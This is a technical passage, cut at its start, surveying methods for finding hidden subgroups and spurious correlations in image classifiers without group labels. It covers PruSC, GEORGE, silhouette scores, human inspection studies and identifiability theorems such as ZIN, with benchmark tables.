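where each z⁺ is the embedding of an example from the same class but a different cluster, each z⁻ comes from the same cluster, whatever its class, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when examples of one class move together across clusters and when neighbours within a cluster move apart. If the clusters follow the background, this brings waterbirds on land closer to waterbirds on water.

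PruSC needs no group labels, even for tuning. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of ERM, group DRO using the true groups, and refitting only the last layer on PruSC's subset.

| Dataset | ERM | Last layer only | PruSC | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 67.7% | 89.7% | 88.7% |
| ISIC, with artificial patches | 34.4% | 48.8% | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 87.0% |

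On ISIC, PruSC's training data had no malignant lesions with a patch, whereas group DRO's included artificial examples of that group. On Waterbirds, PruSC's gain was a little over half of group DRO's.

Further tests on CelebA show that the contrastive loss is essential. Without it, pruning and retraining on the same subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.8%, compared with 89.6% for the full method. Replacing the clusters with the true values of the spurious attribute gave only 84.8%, so a cluster's usefulness doesn't depend only on how well it matches the labelled groups. Purity still matters, since results with fewer than eight clusters, which were less pure, were generally low and varied from run to run.

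PruSC also reduced several correlations at once. Hair colour in CelebA is correlated with beards and make-up as well as gender. Accuracy on the minority group rose from 48.5% to 91.0% for gender, from 42.3% to 92.1% for beards and from 79.0% to 89.9% for heavy make-up. But for groups defined by whether the person was young, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%. ERM had no large gap for age, and breaking up the clusters created a weaker group.

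## Can anyone tell, without group labels, whether the clusters are right?

PruSC made the classifier worse on one of the age groups, which was visible only because CelebA has attribute labels. Without such labels, one has to judge a clustering by how compact the clusters are, by the classifier's accuracy on each cluster, or by looking at the images.

### Silhouette scores

GEORGE relies on the silhouette score, which would have led it to choose the worse clusters on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues found that clusters of general-purpose BiT embeddings matched blond men far better than GEORGE's usual clusters did, but had a much lower silhouette score.

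Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. GEORGE's usual clusters on CelebA divide a single number per face, while the BiT clusters use 2,048. Suppose two clusters of equal size have centres a distance D apart, and the points vary around the centres with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d independent directions. When d is large, two points in the same cluster are about √(2d) apart and two points in different clusters about √(2d + D²) apart, so the silhouette score is roughly

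$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2d}{2d+D^2}}$$

With d = 2,048 and D = 10, the clusters have almost no overlap, yet the score is about 0.01. Cutting a single one-dimensional bell curve in half gives a score of about 0.55, even though the curve contains no clusters. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so their scores don't shrink this far, but the scores are still biased downward.

Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, prove more generally that scoring each clustering in its own embedding may not identify the better one, however much data there is, even if the score ranks clusterings correctly *within* each embedding. They propose scoring every clustering in the same set of embeddings, keeping only embeddings that rank the clusterings similarly. *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering* (2024) reports an example of this problem, using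 photographs of traffic signs. The paper's method recovered the types of sign much more accurately than the baseline did, but the baseline's clusters had the higher silhouette score.

There is also good evidence for the silhouette score. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered 26 image datasets using networks trained only on ImageNet. They first reduced the embeddings with UMAP, which avoids much of the problem with high-dimensional embeddings, and then measured the silhouette score. It correlated strongly with how well the clusters matched the true labels.

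However, the labels in that study mostly described the main subject of each picture, such as the model of an aircraft or the species of a bird. Hidden groups differ in something secondary, within a known class. A high score within that class is evidence of a prominent division, but the clusters could differ by pose rather than background.

### The number of clusters

GEORGE also uses the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, which worked reasonably well on undersampled MNIST. Worst-group accuracy was 95.7% with the automatic choice, 96.3% when Sohoni and colleagues fixed the number at five per class, and 95.9% with ten per class, so the exact number hardly mattered in this range. On their other datasets, too, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of clusters grew.

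Someone without group labels can't see where accuracy peaks, and accuracy on the worst cluster is a poor substitute because it tends to fall as the clusters get smaller. Suppose a classifier is right on 96% of images of every kind, so there is no weak group to find. Dividing 5,000 validation images at random into 100 clusters of 50 gives about a 77% chance that at least one cluster has six or more errors, an accuracy of 88% or less. With two clusters of 2,500, both accuracies would almost certainly be within about a percentage point of 96%.

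### Accuracy on the worst cluster

With a fixed clustering, the worst cluster's accuracy might still serve as an estimate of worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues compared the two for both ERM and GEORGE:

| Dataset and clusters | ERM, worst group | ERM, worst cluster | GEORGE, worst group | GEORGE, worst cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.3% |
| Undersampled MNIST | 93.9% | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
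| CelebA, loss component | 40.3% | 56.7% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| CelebA, BiT embeddings | 40.3% | 33.9% | 87.3% | 83.3% |

Worst-cluster accuracy works well as a warning. ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% overall but 76.8% on the worst cluster, and on CelebA it was 95.7% overall but 56.7% on the worst cluster. Gaps this large are a clear sign that something is wrong.

Impure clusters make the classifier look safer than it is, because a cluster's accuracy and loss are averages over the minority images and the easier ones mixed in with them. The least pure Waterbirds cluster has a precision of 0.19. If the classifier were 63.3% accurate on the birds on land in that cluster and 97% accurate on the others, the cluster's accuracy would be 90.6%. The reported 76.8% is lower because clustering by the loss component also collects difficult birds on water. If this is the worst cluster and accuracy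 on its birds on land is 63.3%, accuracy on its birds on water must be about 80%.

The estimate can also be too low. The worst BiT cluster had 33.9% accuracy, below the 40.3% for all blond men, perhaps because it contained a harder subset of them. On undersampled MNIST, the clustering often found a small group of 7s with a line through the middle, on which accuracy was below 90%. The estimate was then lower than the worst accuracy on any digit, because the digit labels don't separate these 7s from the others.

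Sohoni and colleagues suggest using the change in worst-cluster accuracy to estimate how much GEORGE improves on ERM. With the BiT clusters, the estimate is close to the true improvement (49.4 points estimated, 47.0 true). On Waterbirds, however, worst-cluster accuracy rose by only 1.5 points while worst-group accuracy rose by 12.9. Dilution explains most of this gap, since a 12.9-point gain for 19% of a cluster raises the cluster's accuracy by only about 2.5 points.

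On CelebA with the loss component, the estimated gain of 14.1 points is close to the true gain of 13.4, but apparently by coincidence. At the minimum precision of 0.14, the men's improvement would add only about 2 points to the cluster's accuracy, so the other 12 must have come from the women in it. GEORGE did worse on this dataset than group DRO with random groups, yet someone without labels would have seen a 14-point improvement and concluded that the clusters were good. Training on a set of clusters tends to raise accuracy on the worst of them whether or not they match the groups that matter.

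### Can people recognise the groups?

Another check is to show people the images in a cluster and ask what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether this leads people to correct conclusions. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and studied its failures on five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs in which the network often missed the object. As a baseline, the researchers drew 20 groups at random from the misclassified photographs.

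The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, without knowing which algorithm had produced them. For each group, they looked at the top 20 photographs, wrote a hypothesis about the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on, and marked the photographs that fitted it. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photographs that might fit the description, then selected up to 40 that did. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses:

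| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. People who looked at random errors formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time. Domino doubled that rate, but about a quarter of the hypotheses were still wrong. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot may be partly due to CLIP, which was used both in Domino's embeddings and in the search for test photographs.

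For the two algorithms, hypotheses that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct (correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms look for errors, and so can pick an unrepresentative sample of a group. For example, suppose the network misses 30% of all trains and also 30% of the trains in 200 snowy photographs. An algorithm could then show 20 of the 60 snowy photographs with a missed train, and the group would look coherent even though snow doesn't make the network miss more trains.

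People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

Later studies have mostly measured coherence or user preference rather than correctness. In *VLSlice* (2023), 22 people searched for groups with either an interactive tool or a comparison tool, and those with the interactive tool collected more images in more coherent groups. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners which of two methods they preferred, and all four chose the newer one. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which looks for failures of language models, had five annotators pick out an intruder placed in each cluster, which also tests coherence. The annotators also judged whether the descriptions of the failures were correct and useful, but such judgements are weaker evidence than measuring accuracy on further examples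 that fit the description.

The data also limits inspection. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding failures in tasks such as object detection, points out that statistical analysis may miss a kind of failure that is rare in the evaluation set.

### Two features that could swap roles

Better scores and more careful inspection would help with these problems. But sometimes the training data simply don't contain the answer. Suppose the task is to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones using the shape and colour of the cap. Half of the mushrooms are poisonous. Each feature has two values, one typical of each class, and each matches the class in 90% of cases, independently of the other. Every class then divides as follows:

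| Shape | Colour | Share of class | If colour is spurious | If shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 81% | Majority | Majority |
| Matches | Differs | 9% | Minority | Majority |
| Differs | Matches | 9% | Majority | Minority |
| Differs | Differs | 1% | Minority | Minority |

Shape may be a reliable though imperfect sign of poison everywhere, while colour matches the class only in the region where people collected the data. Or the roles of shape and colour may be reversed. The data would be the same in both cases, so no calculation on the data can determine which is true.

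The choice matters in a new region where the spurious feature matches the class only 10% of the time. A classifier that follows shape is 90% accurate there if colour is spurious, but only 10% accurate if shape is spurious. Choosing at random whenever the two features disagree gives 50% accuracy in either case, and no rule can guarantee more.

Perfect clustering doesn't help. It would find all four combinations of shape and colour in each class, and a classifier trained with group DRO on those groups would learn to ignore both features. Because each combination occurs in both classes, lowering the loss on poisonous mushrooms with a given appearance raises it on edible ones that look the same. The largest group loss is smallest when the classifier gives every mushroom a 50% chance of being poisonous.

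The mushroom example depends on both features being imperfect predictors of the label. In Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label, apart from labelling errors, while the background matches it only 95% of the time. With enough data, a model could learn that the background adds no information about the label once it has recognised the bird. Colored MNIST is closer to the mushroom example, since random label changes make the digit an imperfect predictor too.

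### What Lin and colleagues proved

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this point in *ZIN*. They consider data pooled from several *environments*, such as hospitals or regions, with no record of which example came from which. An *invariant* feature has the same relationship with the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relationship with the label changes. They show in Theorem 1 that for any pooled data with a spurious correlation, a different choice of invariant and spurious features could have produced exactly the same data. It is therefore impossible to tell which features are invariant from inputs and labels alone.

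In their example, one feature matches the label in 75% of the pooled data and a second matches it in 85%. The first feature could be invariant, while the second matches the label in 80% of one environment and 90% of another. Alternatively, the second could be invariant, while the first matches the label in 80% of one environment and 70% of the other. Both possibilities give the same pooled distribution.

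Colored MNIST fits the first case. For the second, Lin and colleagues built a variant called MCOLOR, in which colour is invariant and the digit is spurious. The test set in each case reverses the spurious correlation. They compared ERM with EIIL, which infers the environments from a first network's behaviour, and with invariant risk minimization, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment and needs the environments as input. The test accuracies were:

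| Method | Given the environments? | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that whatever the first network relies on is spurious. This holds for Colored MNIST but not for MCOLOR, where EIIL does far worse than ordinary training. GEORGE's loss component, SPARE and FACTS make related assumptions, such as that the spurious attribute is easier to learn. The theorem shows that a method needs some assumption of this kind and that inputs and labels alone can't confirm it, though it doesn't show that these assumptions are usually false.

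### Separating the factors without labels

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without labels, it is also impossible in general to separate an image into underlying factors, such as background, pose and species, that could then be inspected one by one. If the factors are independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that have the same distribution and produce the same images.

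The simplest case has two independent factors z₁ and z₂, each following a standard bell curve. The two mixtures

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and follow standard bell curves. If z₁ is the amount of water in the background and z₂ is the bird's pose, a method could return the two mixtures instead, and nothing in the distribution of images would show that it had made a mistake.

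Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Label-free measures, such as how accurately a model reconstructed its inputs, did not reliably identify the models that separated the factors well.

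Their results also bear on the common practice of tuning a method on a labelled benchmark and reusing the settings elsewhere. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on another dataset only 59.3% of the time, even with the same measure of success, compared with 80.7% on the same dataset with a new random seed. These experiments concern separating factors rather than clustering, but they suggest that settings tuned on Waterbirds may not help much with a hospital's x-rays.

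*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account for whatever structure real data may have. Some solutions may be more natural for a given model and dataset, and training may find them. But success then depends on the match between model and data, which the theorem shows we can't assume.

### What mixture assumptions make possible

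Data that form separate clouds avoid the problem with the two bell curves, because the clouds' positions are informative. A finite mixture of Gaussians is *identifiable*, meaning that only one set of clouds and proportions could have produced its distribution. GEORGE's Theorem 1 relies on this property by assuming that every group is Gaussian.

Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018) give an example without that assumption in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering*. They take a mixture of three Gaussians and allow each group to have any shape whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. There are then three equally valid ways to describe the data as two groups, depending on which two Gaussians one combines. Knowing that there are two groups with well-separated centres therefore isn't enough to identify them.

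The same could happen with waterbirds on ocean, bamboo and forest backgrounds. If each background formed its own cloud, the correct grouping would put bamboo and forest together as land, but putting ocean and forest together would fit the data equally well. Aragam and colleagues prove that the groups become identifiable under extra conditions, which roughly require each group's pieces to lie closer to one another than to those of other groups. These conditions are a formal version of cluster-separability, and an attribute is entangled when cluster-separability fails for it.

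*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) extends the positive result from the clouds to data generated from them. The paper assumes that hidden features z follow a Gaussian mixture and that the data are x = f(z) plus noise, where f is made of linear pieces, as in many standard networks. Under some further conditions on f, the distribution of x determines the distribution of z up to an *affine* transformation (stretching, rotating, shearing or shifting the whole space), even if the number of clouds is unknown.

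An invertible affine transformation doesn't change the probability that a point came from a given cloud, so recovering the points up to such a transformation is enough for clustering with a Gaussian mixture. It isn't enough for k-means, because stretching the space can change which clusters k-means finds.

The result partly fills a gap in GEORGE's theory, which requires recovering the hidden features from the images. But it applies to a generative model that reproduces the image distribution exactly, whereas GEORGE uses a classifier's embedding, which can discard information. Identifiability also means only that unlimited data would determine the answer, and training may still not find it. Even with a complete list of clouds, we couldn't tell which difference between them is spurious, as the mushroom example shows.

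### What a little extra information adds

**A small labelled sample** lets researchers measure cluster precision and recall directly. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using one to choose between clusterings, which would have corrected the wrong choice made using the silhouette score on CelebA. Estimating precision takes few labels. With 100 random images from a cluster whose precision is 0.19, the standard error is about 0.04, small enough to distinguish 0.19 from the 0.05 expected by chance.

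Measuring worst-group accuracy takes more labels. A random sample of 200 waterbirds would include only about ten on land, and an accuracy of 60% on ten images has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Labeling images from the cluster where birds on land are common is more efficient, but the birds found there may not be typical of the whole group. Either way, someone has to know which attribute to label.

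With a text description, one can test a guess about a cluster. If the description is "trains in snow", one can collect other photographs of trains in snow and measure the model's accuracy on them, as Johnson and colleagues did, rather than rely on the photographs in the cluster. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for this that looks for all the examples that fit a description, including those the model gets right. A description can also specify what the classifier should use. In the mushroom example, the instruction "judge by shape" would settle the question, much as the word "bird" does for SupER.

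Data from a second environment can show which feature is stable. Suppose shape matches the class in 90% of mushrooms in each of two regions, while colour matches it in 95% in one region and 85% in the other. In the pooled data, shape and colour predict the class about equally well, but comparing the regions shows that colour is the unstable feature. This is why invariant risk minimization succeeded on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR.

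The environments themselves need not be recorded if other information about each example is available, such as its date or location. Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, learns to divide the data using only this extra information, and searches for the division in which the classifier's features look least stable. They prove that it identifies the invariant features, given some technical assumptions, if two conditions hold:

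1. Once the invariant features are known, the extra information says nothing more about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on the extra information changes its relationship with the label.

Both conditions are essentially necessary. Dividing the data by label violates the first, because even an invariant feature then looks unstable. Clusters formed within each class also depend on the label, so they can't serve as environments for ZIN, although they can still be used as groups for group DRO.

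Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on a version of CelebA in which the task is to recognise smiling and the spurious attribute is gender. They gave ZIN annotations such as whether the person is young or wears glasses, but not gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, no better than ERM, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization, which used environments based on gender, reached 75.0%.

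The choice of extra information matters as well as the amount. Lin and colleagues trained land-cover classifiers on satellite data from outside Africa and tested them on Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ERM, 62.5% with ZIN using climate measurements, and 66.1% with ZIN using latitude and longitude. They attribute the difference between the two ZIN results to the first condition, because climate helps to predict what grows in a place.
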